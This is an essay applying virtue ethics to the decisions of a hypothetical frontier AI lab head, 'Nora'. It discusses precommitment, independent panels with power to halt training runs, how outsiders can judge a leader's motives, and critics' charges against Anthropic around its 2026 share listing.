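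The heads of frontier labs are nearly always in a hurry. If the situationists are right, replacing Nora with a nicer person might change very little, because the new head would face the same launches and investors. Asking what a virtuous head would do might also be pointless if nobody is virtuous in the relevant sense.

Defenders of virtue ethics reply that they never thought full virtue was common, or that one act could reveal a person's character. The experiment shows at most that few people are reliably compassionate. One in ten of the hurried students did stop. This is a fair defence of the criterion, which depends on what a virtuous person would do, not on how many virtuous people there are. But if virtue is this rare, a company would be foolish to rely on hiring a chief executive who has it.

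The two sides can agree about what Nora should do. Doris imagines that a colleague with whom you have long been flirting invites you to dinner while your partner is away. He advises you to decline rather than trust your character to get you through the evening. Rosy reasons similarly about the wedding. Nora can't control when her rivals release their models, but she can decide in a quiet month who will make the decisions in a frantic one.

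### Who can untie the knots?

Ulysses also blocked his crew's ears with wax, so that the song would not tempt them too, and told them to tie him more tightly if he begged them to let him go. Similarly, the people who enforce a lab head's restraints should not share her temptation, and she should not be able to order them to lift those restraints.

Anthropic's filing to go public, in October 2026, describes several restraints on its leaders. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so a higher share price gives them less reason to hurry. A board can normally replace a chief executive, so the trust is a real check on someone like Nora, but it is slow, and electing directors does not let the trustees stop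 a training run directly. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so its strength depends on whose consent an amendment needs.

On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share. They lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This reduces the pull of money but not their power, because they can give away the equity and keep the vote. The pledges would also do little about Nora's rivalry. A founder with shares worth $10 billion would still have $2 billion, and she might even hurry for the sake of the charities due to receive the rest.

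OpenAI's restraints apply more directly to its models. The rapid halt system it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* would be valuable if a model were breaking out of a test. But Nora can already call a halt and doesn't want to. A faster system would help only if someone else could give the order and she could neither cancel it nor dismiss that person afterwards.

OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. These would help Nora more, because it is harder to approve a model without proper scrutiny in launch week if somebody must first write down why it is safe. But a company can relax rules it made for itself, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitments to pause.

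Carlsmith took private precautions when he joined Anthropic. He kept himself financially free to leave, and planned to stay comfortable even if shares in the company, or in the AI industry as a whole, lost their value. He already owned other stocks that depended on AI. Nobody enforces this plan, and he could undo it by getting used to a more expensive life. But it weakens the temptation itself, while a binding constraint only limits his ability to act on it. Nora should copy the plan, though a lab head with plenty of money can still badly want to win.

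She therefore needs people who can overrule her and who must not depend on her for their information. Suppose, using invented figures, that in launch weeks Nora misses 40% of real dangers and an outside panel misses 20%. If either can stop a run and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 8% of the dangers (0.4 × 0.2). But if the panel sees only Nora's summary, it will tend to miss the same dangers she does, and the share missed by both could be close to 40%.

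The panel will also cause some unnecessary pauses. If Nora and the panel would each independently stop 10% of safe runs by mistake, together they will stop 19%. She may reasonably object that these delays could give the lead to a less careful lab, and she can put that objection to the panel. If well-informed people who own no shares in her company are not persuaded, she should consider whether her own shares are influencing her judgment.

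Nora could give the panel its own access to test results and the sole power to restart a run it has stopped. Sooner or later she will want to change these terms, and her reason will seem excellent to her. The agreement could delay any change by six months, by which time the rival's launch will be over.

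## Does it matter why the lab head acts, and can outsiders tell?

Suppose Nora signs the agreement. The following spring, one of her models behaves strangely in a test, and she halts its training for six weeks. The test frightened her, but her head of communications had also told her that regulators would welcome a pause, and she enjoys reading about her restraint in the newspapers. If a virtuous head would also have halted the run, Nora did what a virtuous person would do, at least if "do" covers only the act and not the reasons for it.

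### Two standards for the same act

Hursthouse allowed both readings of "do" in a 2006 essay that van Zyl quotes. On the thin reading, an honest deed is right whatever the motive. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives correct change only because cheating would be bad for business, still does the honest thing. Hursthouse keeps this standard because we all have a strong interest in people doing what is honest and just, and life goes on tolerably well even when many of them do it to win favour or avoid legal trouble.

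The demanding standard, which Ruth failed when she sent Owen a civil email and went to lunch, also counts reasons and feelings. Hursthouse gives the example of a colleague who speaks plainly in a meeting. She approves at first, because plain speaking helps a department to run, but withdraws her approval when she discovers that he is usually evasive and manipulative and told the truth this time only to upset somebody. She says the same words would have been right coming from an honest colleague, but this man "would have done better to hold his tongue".

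That last remark is hard to extend to a frontier lab. Suppose Nora learns that a rival she can't stand has hidden an alarming test result, and she tells the regulator because she wants to see him humiliated. Her motive is as bad as the colleague's, but she should certainly speak up, because people could die if she didn't. Nora can use the demanding standard to judge whether to be proud of herself, but the thin one is more useful to the people at risk.

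### When the motive decides everything

Michael Slote holds that the agent's actual motive determines whether an act is right. According to van Zyl's formulation of his view in *In defence of agent-based virtue ethics*, an act is right if and only if it expresses a virtuous motive, or at least does not express a vicious one. Slote treats good motives such as benevolence as good in themselves and does not explain them through flourishing, so he avoids the larger circularity that Hursthouse left open in her footnote about flourishing.

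Slote's criterion faces a serious objection. *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* retells an example by Ramon Das in which a man is dating a woman whose young child falls into a swimming pool. The man cares nothing for the child, but he dives in and saves the child because he hopes the grateful mother will sleep with him. On Slote's criterion the rescue is wrong, but nearly everyone would say that he did the right thing for a bad reason.

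Slote discusses a similar case, in which a prosecutor does his job out of malice towards the defendant. He says the prosecutor acts wrongly but still has a duty to prosecute, because dropping the case would show too little concern for his job. Michael Brady replies that this is paradoxical. If the prosecutor has a duty to prosecute because not prosecuting would express a bad motive, then he should also have a duty not to prosecute, because prosecuting would express malice. Likewise, if Nora's only motive for pausing were vanity and her only motive for carrying on were greed, she would have a duty to pause and a duty to carry on.

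Van Zyl removes the paradox by separating guidance from assessment. Nora ought to do what a virtuous person would choose, which is to pause. If she then pauses out of pure vanity, she does her duty but still acts wrongly. This is consistent, but it brings back something very close to Hursthouse's criterion for anyone deciding what to do.

Nora's mixed motives create a further difficulty for Slote. Her pause expressed both concern for people and vanity, so it seems to be both right and wrong. *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches* considers two ways to fix this problem, using the example of a philanthropist who funds a hospital partly out of benevolence and partly for his reputation.

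Daniel Doviak would give each motive a score, from 0 to 1 for a virtue and from 0 to −1 for a vice. The right act is the available one with the highest total. If Nora's pause scores 0.5 for concern and −0.4 for vanity, its total is 0.1. But if she could have paused without the vanity, that option would have scored 0.5, so the pause she ordered was wrong. Under this theory, a terrible act can also be right. Suppose Larry, who loves stealing, can bring himself to consider only stealing out of envy or stealing out of boredom. Boredom is slightly less vicious, so he ought to steal out of boredom. Similarly, a lab head who could seriously consider only racing for money or racing for revenge ought to race for whichever motive is less vicious.

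J.P. Walsh holds that an act is right if it achieves what a good motive aims at. Nora's pause is right if it makes people safer, and the press coverage that satisfies her vanity is a separate result. This account works for Nora, who was partly sincere. It doesn't work for Das's rescuer unless he also had some small wish to spare the mother grief, and he may have had none. Similarly, a thoroughly cynical lab head might pause only to impress investors, and the pause could still save lives.

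It seems better to accept Hursthouse's thin standard for the pause and to use Nora's motives to decide how much credit she deserves.

### Thinking about one's own virtue

Damian Cox, in *Agent-based theories of right action* (2006), thinks that such tests also fail the person trying to decide. He proposes that if an act is right, there must be a morally permissible way of reasoning towards it that identifies what makes it right. Suppose Nora's pause is right because it expresses her concern for people. To identify what makes it right, she would have to ask, "Would a pause express my concern?" But someone concerned about people would ask whether the model might hurt them. Cox calls Nora's question "moral narcissism".

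He illustrates this with Alma and Quincy Hazzard, invented parents in seventeenth-century New England who come to believe that an angel wants them to kill their thirteen-year-old son to save his soul. They wait, pray, receive the same message on several nights, and consult a spiritual adviser, who is sceptical until he has such a dream himself. Then they kill the boy. When they ask what would be best for their son, they reach a false answer, but they are at least thinking about him. If they asked instead what would best express their care for him, killing him might be the correct answer, but they would be thinking about themselves.

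Cox expects defenders of agent-based theories to reply that the Hazzards may have acted rightly, given their beliefs. That reply is alarming when applied to the head of a frontier lab, because she could love humanity, deliberate for months and consult many colleagues who share all her assumptions, and still get everyone killed.

Cox also directs his argument at Hursthouse, since a person who asks what a virtuous agent would do is checking her act against a standard when she should be looking at other people. The v-rules weaken this objection, because to find out whether a training run would be reckless, Nora has to look at what the model might do and who could stop it. She would be a narcissist only if she minded being called reckless more than she minded the danger. The objection does apply to a lab head who spends the meeting wondering how a wise leader would come across.

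### Judging friends and judging the powerful

Outsiders who want to apply the demanding standard to a lab head must find out her motives. Van Zyl warns that people who judge others this way often behave badly themselves. Her first example is Mary, a married mother of two, who tells a friend that she had an abortion because she could not cope with another baby. To decide whether the abortion was selfish or responsible, the friend would have to question Mary about her life instead of comforting her, as a friend should.

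Van Zyl also imagines a mother who has just taken a course in virtue ethics. When her teenage son offers to do the dishes, she withholds praise until she can rule out that he is manipulating her, which is mean of her. In a real case, David Pugh fought off five intruders armed with machetes with his bare hands. Van Zyl invents a friend who points out that by Aristotle's standards this was not true courage. The friend is a hypocrite, since he would almost certainly have done no better. She concludes that a good judge cares about more than accuracy. Such a judge respects privacy and usually gives people the benefit of the doubt, but speaks up when someone's conduct is plainly vicious.

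Van Zyl is writing about friends, relatives and colleagues, so her warnings apply only in part to someone whose decisions endanger strangers. It would be intrusive to ask Mary for her reasons, but a lab head's reasons for starting a training run are everybody's business, even though her private life is not. Charity also puts different people at risk. If I trust a friend who doesn't deserve it, I usually suffer most of the consequences myself, whereas a regulator who wrongly gives a lab head the benefit of the doubt exposes people to harm who never agreed to be so generous.

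The charge that the critics are hypocrites applies better to the lab case, since few people who accuse lab heads of greed have ever turned down a billion dollars. But an important difference is that Pugh never advertised his courage, while a company that recruits staff and raises money on the strength of its good character invites people to check it.

Judging someone's motives unfairly is still wrong. Van Zyl's Jack warns a colleague that Paula is helpful only when she wants something, and if he is mistaken, he does her real harm. If critics call every pause a publicity stunt, they may be unfair to a sincere lab head, and they also teach insincere ones that they gain nothing by pausing.

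### What a pause reveals

Outsiders still have a good reason to care about motives, because they help predict what a lab head will do next. If Nora paused because she was frightened, she may pause again when nobody is watching, which she probably won't do if she paused for the applause.

A popular pause is poor evidence of whether the lab head is sincere. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sincere head in Nora's situation would order one 90% of the time, and a head who cared only about her reputation 80% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now be about 53% confident that Nora is sincere (0.9 ÷ 1.7). Suppose instead that she pauses just before a sale of shares, her investors are furious, and the newspapers call her hysterical. If a sincere head would do this 60% of the time and one who cared only about her reputation 5%, someone starting from the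 same even odds should be about 92% confident (0.60 ÷ 0.65).

So outsiders learn most from good acts that require the company to give something up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives credit on roughly this basis in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), where he says he greatly appreciates some of what Anthropic does, including things that involve substantial sacrifice, and finds other things deeply disappointing. But even a sacrifice doesn't show that a lab head has the virtues, because she may be sincere about safety but cowardly about telling her investors.

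### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and is making a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The signatories include the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and R. Jay Wallace.

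Most of these charges combine a claim about conduct with a claim about character:

| Charge | What outsiders can check | What they mostly have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| It warns of self-improving AI but races to build it | Its warnings, its research and the pace of its releases | Whether its leaders believe the warnings |
| It uses safety branding | What it tells investors, recruits and customers | Whether the branding is sincere |
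| It quietly weakened its pledges | Successive versions of the pledges, and what it announced | Whether it hoped nobody would notice |
| It lobbied for self-serving rules | Its letters and draft bills | Whether it thought the rules were good for everyone |
| It is recklessly amassing power | Its precautions, incidents and voting rights | Whether its leaders want power for its own sake |

Anthropic's replies also include both claims that outsiders can test and claims that they can't. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful lab can succeed commercially. Outsiders can partly test this by checking whether rivals have copied its precautions. They can't test the spokesperson's further claim that the company remains true to its vision. In September, Anthropic said in another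 statement, reported in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. People can hold the company to this if a government ever proposes one.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes its shares to investors, is a good test of the thin standard. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's complaint that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it. But Nolan reports that the prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company's lawyers may have insisted on that warning, but investors still received it, and on the thin standard printing it was the honest thing to do. The sales pitch may still have misled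 investors if it made the danger sound remote.

Critics of Anthropic's governance have made more detailed charges, and the best of these are about documents. In its 2023 safety policy, the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. The critics say that later versions dropped this promise without listing the change, which anybody can check by comparing the versions. They also object that some departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company and not to reveal that they had signed. A co-founder replied in 2024 that this practice conflicted with the company's mission, and that the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them. He also said that some earlier agreements had been unclear. Former employees disputed this, and the wording of the agreements could settle it.

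The critics' case is weaker when they infer what the leaders intended. At least one early investor came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier forward, but it later did. The investor may have read too much into a vague remark, or Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may have meant to mislead. These explanations imply very different things about his character, and outsiders can hardly tell which is true. They can still conclude that the company should put its promises in writing.

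Lobbying is harder to judge, even with the documents. When California considered a safety bill in 2024, Anthropic asked that the state be able to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, arguing that the field was too young for anyone to know the best precautions. A company that wanted to avoid lawsuits would have made the same argument. Mowshowitz thought a more recent draft bill that leaked from Anthropic was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A reader could agree with him and still not know whether the drafters were selfish or mistaken.

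Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a more careful approach in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He admits that he is not sure what the right thing to do is in such dire circumstances, but he argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence must also do everything possible to change those circumstances. He compares the company's behaviour with what its leaders say they believe. For example, an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says that Amodei changed the subject to what Coxon had meant by resigning. Viewers can check whether Amodei answered, but they can't confirm from a recording that the company's communications are "slimy", as Soares calls them, because a person may dodge a question out of calculation or because he is flustered.

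The word "safe" is also ambiguous. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Someone could make that forecast while thinking everybody at the company is admirable. Mowshowitz observes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. So Anthropic could be safer than its rivals, as its admirers say, and also "not a safe AI company".

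The statement and its organiser also suggest two different pictures of Anthropic's leaders. If they merely *use* safety branding, they are cynics. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned in a comment quoted by Constantin of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", and people who have convinced themselves are sincere, like the Hazzards. Outsiders probably can't tell which picture is more accurate, or whether both are unfair. In any of these cases, it would be useful to have inspectors with the right to read the test results and stop a run, and outsiders can ask for them.

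## Does the virtuous person explain why an act is right, or only point to it?

An inspector who stops a reckless training run will probably say that it endangered people who never agreed to the risk. She is unlikely to add that a virtuous chief executive would have stopped it too. If her explanation is complete without that addition, Hursthouse's criterion may pick out the right acts without explaining what makes them right.

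### The drowning stranger

Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, make this objection with a simpler case. Someone is drowning, and you could save her safely and with almost no effort. You ought to save her because otherwise she will die. A virtuous person would want you to save her for the same reason. So the danger to her life explains both your duty and the virtuous person's wish, and the wish does not explain the duty.

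Copp and Sobel accept that, roughly, an act is right if and only if a fully informed virtuous person would want you to do it. But they compare virtue to a telescope, which helps people detect what matters, rather than a searchlight whose beam gives the world its moral features. They agree with Philippa Foot's remark that we can condemn what Hitler and Pol Pot ordered without knowing what kind of men they were.

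*In Defense of the Primacy of the Virtues* (Kawall 2009) quotes Julia Driver, who puts the objection as a dilemma about why a virtuous person would advise an act. If she has no reason, her advice is arbitrary, but if she has one, that reason seems to make the act right, and we could have consulted it without her. A virtuous lab head who halted a training run on a whim would be no authority on whether halting was right. If she halted it because it might kill people who never accepted the risk, she would be relying on a reason the inspector has already given.

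### Das's circle

Ramon Das suspects that Hursthouse's theory is circular. She explains right action through the virtues, but benevolence seems to be a virtue precisely because it leads people to do right things, such as relieving suffering. Her appeal to flourishing may not help. Hacker-Wright (2010) explains in *Virtue Ethics without Right Action* that Hursthouse thinks we learn what flourishing is partly by being told "decent people do this, not that", and Das replies that whoever tells us this must already know which acts are right. Sarkar (2014), in *Annas*, brings a similar charge against Julia Annas, who holds that a just soul is disposed to do just acts.

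This circularity would matter in practice. Some founders believe that boldness with enormous stakes is a virtue, and that cautious people merely lack it. If we can't tell whether such boldness is a virtue until we know whether it is right to gamble with everyone's lives, we can't use the virtues to judge the gamble.

Hursthouse can reply that she never meant to reduce all moral concepts to virtue, as her treatment of charity shows. On this view, we can test the founders' boldness by asking how it affects people, without first deciding which acts are right. She can also agree that the rescue is right because it benefits the drowning woman.

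This breaks the circle, but it makes the virtuous person less important. If benefits and harms already explain why the rescue is right, she seems only to point to the right act. Kawall reports that Johan Brännmark doubts whether a theory of this kind is clearly virtue ethics, though Kawall thinks Aristotle's theory probably works this way. Hursthouse said in 2006 that she was no longer interested in defending virtue ethics as an entirely separate approach to ethics.

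What philosophers call Hursthouse's theory matters little to a lab head, but the theory has a gap. She does not think that right acts are simply those that produce the most benefit, so she needs to explain how facts about benefit lead to a verdict on which act is right. Copp and Sobel also find it unclear why she insists on explaining rightness through virtue after declining to explain benefit that way.

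### Does approval make an act right?

Kawall gives a stronger reply, that acts are right *because* virtuous people would approve of them. He thinks that Copp and Sobel run together three senses of "Why is this wrong?" His example is torturing puppies:

- If we are asking about this particular act, it is wrong because the puppies suffer terribly.
- If we are asking what general standard it violates, virtuous people would not do or approve of such things, and no simple rule sums up what they approve of.
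- If we are asking what wrongness is, it consists in the disapproval of virtuous people.

Other theories have the same structure. A utilitarian holds that torturing puppies is wrong because it fails to maximise happiness. Her explanation still takes the puppies' suffering into account, because that suffering is why torturing them fails to maximise happiness.

Perhaps a joke is funny only because people with a good sense of humour would laugh at it, even though they are laughing at the punchline and not at their own reaction. In the same way, a virtuous lab head might halt a training run while thinking only about the people in danger, even if the run is wrong because she and people like her would disapprove of it.

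Kawall uses the example of a flag to answer the objection that we seem to see wrongness directly. We also see at once that the Union Jack is a British flag, although there is no "Britishness" in the pattern, because we have learned to see it that way. Ordinary people have likewise learned enough compassion and justice to see cruelty as wrong without thinking about it.

He compares approval with colour vision to show that it need not be arbitrary. People see light with a wavelength of about 660 nanometres as red, and they can't choose to see it differently. Compassionate people respond to suffering just as predictably. When their concerns conflict, they try to make their judgments consistent, partly because justice requires it.

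Kawall shows that the inspector's explanation and the virtuous person's approval can both be correct, but he does not show that the approval is needed. If people had evolved to care nothing for strangers, the best of them might approve of gambling with strangers' lives. Kawall could say that we should judge such gambles by the approval of actual virtuous people. This reply is consistent, but many of us will think that the strangers' deaths would matter regardless of who approved.

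He also admits that he has left "a rather large promissory note" about what makes a trait a virtue. One of his suggestions is that the virtues are the traits we would value in members of a society if we were fully informed about their effects. This would be a good test of whether the founders' boldness is a virtue, but no one has the information it requires.

### What the imagined head adds

Nobody has to settle what wrongness is before stopping a training run. Even if the inspector is right and reckless building is wrong because it endangers people without their consent, a lab head may still have some use for an imagined virtuous colleague.

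The virtuous person might be needed to weigh reasons that no rule ranks. Consent, safety, the hope of cures and the company's promises to its staff may each favor a different choice. A wise person can judge which matters most, as an experienced surgeon can judge whether a frail patient should have an operation. But the patient's condition makes the operation right or wrong, and the surgeon's judgment is only good evidence of whether it is right.

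The virtuous person's judgment may explain more when the reasons leave the matter open. Mara and Ines agreed that withdrawing would raise the risk from 10% to 12%, and still chose differently. Perhaps both choices are permissible only because good people could make either one. If so, the virtuous person does explain why they are permissible, but this doesn't help a lab head decide between them.

An appeal to wise judgment also does little to settle an argument. J.B. Schneewind, quoted by Hacker-Wright, complains that virtue ethics gives people in a dispute no distinctive way to find common ground. If Mara says only that a wise person would withdraw, Ines can reply that a wise person would stay. Each then has to give the wise person's reasons, which they can discuss without mentioning the wise person.

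The imagined colleague is more useful for deciding how to act. "These people never agreed to the risk" may be enough to show that a run should stop, but it doesn't settle how to announce the decision. One lab head might tell the whole company that the launch is off because of the safety team, which would make the team hesitate to raise the alarm again. Another would thank the team in front of everybody. Thanking them is right because speaking up took courage and because other employees are watching, so once again the virtuous person isn't what makes it right. But someone looking only for a principle might never have thought to thank them.

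Imagining the virtuous person can also help expose self-serving reasoning. When Nora's safety team asks for a pause in the week before a rival's launch, Nora could picture a lab head with no shares and no grudge reading the same memo. If the only reason she can think of for refusing is the launch, she should be suspicious of herself. The argument for refusing is bad because it ignores what the team found, and it would be bad even if Nora never pictured anyone else, but doing so may help her notice the problem.

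However, Nora is imagining the wise person herself, and vain people tend to imagine someone who shares their opinions. So this exercise is no substitute for letting outsiders overrule her.

### The honest mistake

The virtuous person would be a poor guide to what is right if she could go badly wrong herself. Kawall's village doctor, who harmed a hundred people because of an allergy nobody could have suspected, seems to be such a case. She was careful, kind and well informed, and she did what a virtuous doctor would characteristically do, so she seems to have acted rightly on Hursthouse's criterion. Kawall excuses her but thinks her act was not right in any sense, whether "right" means praiseworthy, required or merely permissible.

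It seems harsh to call the treatment impermissible, since nobody could have told the doctor not to give it. But we wouldn't want another doctor to repeat it. She did what she ought to have done on the evidence she had, but it was the wrong treatment. We can say both without contradiction as long as we don't use the same word for both judgments.

Suppose a virtuous lab head releases a model that has passed every test anyone could devise, and it then causes thousands of deaths in a way nobody had imagined. She doesn't have the same excuse as the doctor, who had no reason to expect trouble. She knows that nobody fully understands what she has built, so she has reason to expect surprises even if she can't say what they will be.

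A doctor with a new drug would give it to two or three villagers and wait. If she gave it to all hundred people in the village on the first morning and some had an allergic reaction, we would call her reckless, even though she could not have known about the allergy. So a lab head can claim an honest mistake only if she also limited how much harm an unforeseen problem could cause.

She also cannot call the disaster a mistake if she thought it fairly likely. Das (2015), in *Virtue Ethics and Right Action*, argues that any plausible account of how a person should act must consider foreseeable consequences as well as her inner states. A lab head who had good grounds for putting the risk at one in a million, when the true figure was one in ten, resembles the doctor. If she put it at one in ten and went ahead, she was not mistaken about anything, because she foresaw the disaster as a real possibility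 and took the chance.

### Hitting the target

Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, thinks that cases like the doctor's require a different definition. Practical wisdom, she points out, is no help against the "massive ignorance of the entire human species", so a wise and well-meant environmental policy can turn out to be disastrous. Caution can also do harm, as it would if wise officials restricted genetically modified food because little is known about it, and so deprived people of cheap food that was in fact safe. A lab head who withdraws could make a similar mistake if the technology would have been safe and would have cured diseases.

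Swanton therefore defines rightness by success. Her account has two parts:

- An act is virtuous in a certain respect, such as generosity, if and only if it hits the target of that virtue.
- An act is right if and only if it is virtuous overall.

A virtue's target is whatever the virtue aims at. Benevolence usually aims at people's good, so an act can be benevolent even if the person who does it isn't. Some targets are partly or wholly internal to the agent. Determination aims at trying hard for a long time, so a lab head who campaigns for a treaty for ten years and fails has still hit that target. But she has missed the target of justice if justice aims at freeing people from a danger they never accepted.

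We can't tell whether an act is virtuous overall by counting the targets it hits. Swanton imagines Tim, who leaves a fascinating conversation at a conference to talk to a lonely stranger. This is kind, but Tim is always sacrificing himself and has resolved to stop, and the stranger could have made more effort. She thinks that in this context the kindness counts against the act. Similarly, a lab head might be kind to keep an incompetent old friend in charge of security, but that kindness would make the decision worse.

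Swanton distinguishes three standards that "virtuous overall" might set for a right act: it must be the best possible in the circumstances, or one of the best; it must be good enough; or it must not be vicious overall. She prefers the first, and rejects the third because avoiding meanness is not the same as being generous. She calls acts that fall short of the best without being vicious overall "all right", and keeps "wrong" for those that are vicious overall.

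To apply these standards to the four options, suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 10% if a lab head keeps pace, 9% if she limits herself alone, and 12% if she withdraws. She has honestly tried to work this out, but nobody can know the figures.

| Option | Best possible | Good enough | Not overall vicious | Hursthouse's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Not right, because limiting herself would have been safer | Probably right, because she no longer endangers anyone herself | Right | Right, if some virtuous people with her evidence would do it |
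| Keep pace | Not right | Doubtful, because a safer option was open to her | Right, unless she should have known that limiting herself was safer | Right, if some virtuous people with her evidence would do it |
| Limit herself alone | Right | Right | Right | Right, if some virtuous people with her evidence would do it |
| Seek binding limits as well | Required, because leaving this out is never best | Perhaps optional if she withdraws | Required if she would otherwise be feeble or hypocritical | Required |

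The verdicts under "best possible" assume that three extra percentage points of risk matter more than keeping out of the project oneself. Mara would disagree, and Swanton has no formula to settle this. Hursthouse could say that Mara and Ines both acted rightly, but Swanton's preferred standard allows only one right option unless two are equally good. By that standard, probably only one of them acted rightly, and the other's choice was at most all right.

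The verdicts also depend on facts that no one can check. If the true risk after withdrawal were 8% instead of 12%, withdrawing would be best. The lab head who limited herself would then not have acted rightly, even though her evidence, reasons and conduct would be the same. Hursthouse's verdict would not change, as long as "the circumstances" include only what the lab head could have known.

Van Zyl (2009) observes in *Accidental Rightness* that if good consequences make an act right, a person can do the right thing by accident. A lab head might slow down only because she has misread a contract and thinks she has run out of chips. The risk falls from 10% to 9%, and her act is right by the standard of the best possible. Swanton could reply that in some contexts, some virtues aim partly at inner states. In her example, an aid worker who saves lives in a famine acts benevolently whatever he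 feels. After years of this work he comes home depressed and resentful, and his habitual good deeds no longer count as benevolent. A training run that endangers strangers seems closer to the famine, where results matter most.

Swanton's definition would be a bad decision method for a lab head, who can't aim at figures she doesn't have, and Swanton does not offer it as one. It would be more useful to people investigating a disaster. They should ask whether a policy succeeded, and why, when deciding whether to allow it again, but they have to go back to what the lab head could have known if they want to assign blame.

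### Doing without "right"

Some virtue ethicists would stop trying to define right action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Alasdair MacIntyre and Talbot Brewer, who follow Elizabeth Anscombe in thinking that the modern idea of right action is more trouble than it is worth. They can still judge acts as just or cowardly, and as better or worse.

Hacker-Wright sets out an argument by Anscombe, who imagines a court that punishes a man for something everybody knows he did not do. This is plainly unjust, yet modern philosophers think it makes sense to ask whether it might still be "morally right" in some circumstances. They are asking for a further verdict on whether the act is permitted or forbidden, one that doesn't follow from its injustice. Anscombe argued that "permitted" and "forbidden" make sense only if somebody has the authority to make the law. People who believe in a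 divine lawgiver can use the words this way, but most modern moral philosophers don't appeal to one.

Hacker-Wright thinks this removes several of Hursthouse's difficulties. Das's circularity objection, for instance, applies only if flourishing depends on a special notion of moral rightness. If we just ask whether someone acts well as a human being, we can explain acting well in terms of just or brave acts.

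We can stop using the word "right" and still have obligations. Foot held that calling an act "unjust" or "cruel" already implies that one should not do it. She gives the example of the explorer Maklay, who hired a local man on the condition that Maklay would not photograph him. Maklay was tempted to take a picture while the man slept, but he kept his word. Foot explains his obligation by people's need to rely on one another without using force, and a good person responds to that need even when nobody would find out. A lab head who has promised her staff to pause if a test gives a certain result has the same reason to keep her promise, even if she could hide the result.

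Anscombe's advice to call an act "unjust", where that is the fault, instead of "morally wrong" would improve some boardroom discussions. A director who says, "It may be unjust to gamble with people's lives, but is it wrong all things considered?" is often hoping that asking about wrongness will get a more convenient answer than asking about injustice. If he could ask only about injustice, he would have to show that the gamble is not unjust.

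Copp and Sobel reply that people want to know what to do, and that virtue words sometimes support conflicting judgments of the same act. An act may be brave but dishonest, and then we need an overall verdict. Mara and Ines certainly need one, because one of them thinks it unjust to endanger people and the other thinks it callous to leave them in greater danger. Hacker-Wright can answer that they still have to decide what to do, and can discuss it at length, without supposing that a moral law has already settled the matter. This is true, but it doesn't help them decide.

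Foot also pointed out that people can agree on codes that forbid more than the acts that plainly make someone a bad human being. Frontier labs could have an ordinary lawgiver. If a legislature limited the size of training runs, "forbidden" would have a plain meaning, and a lab head who exceeded the limit could not defend herself by saying that good people disagree.
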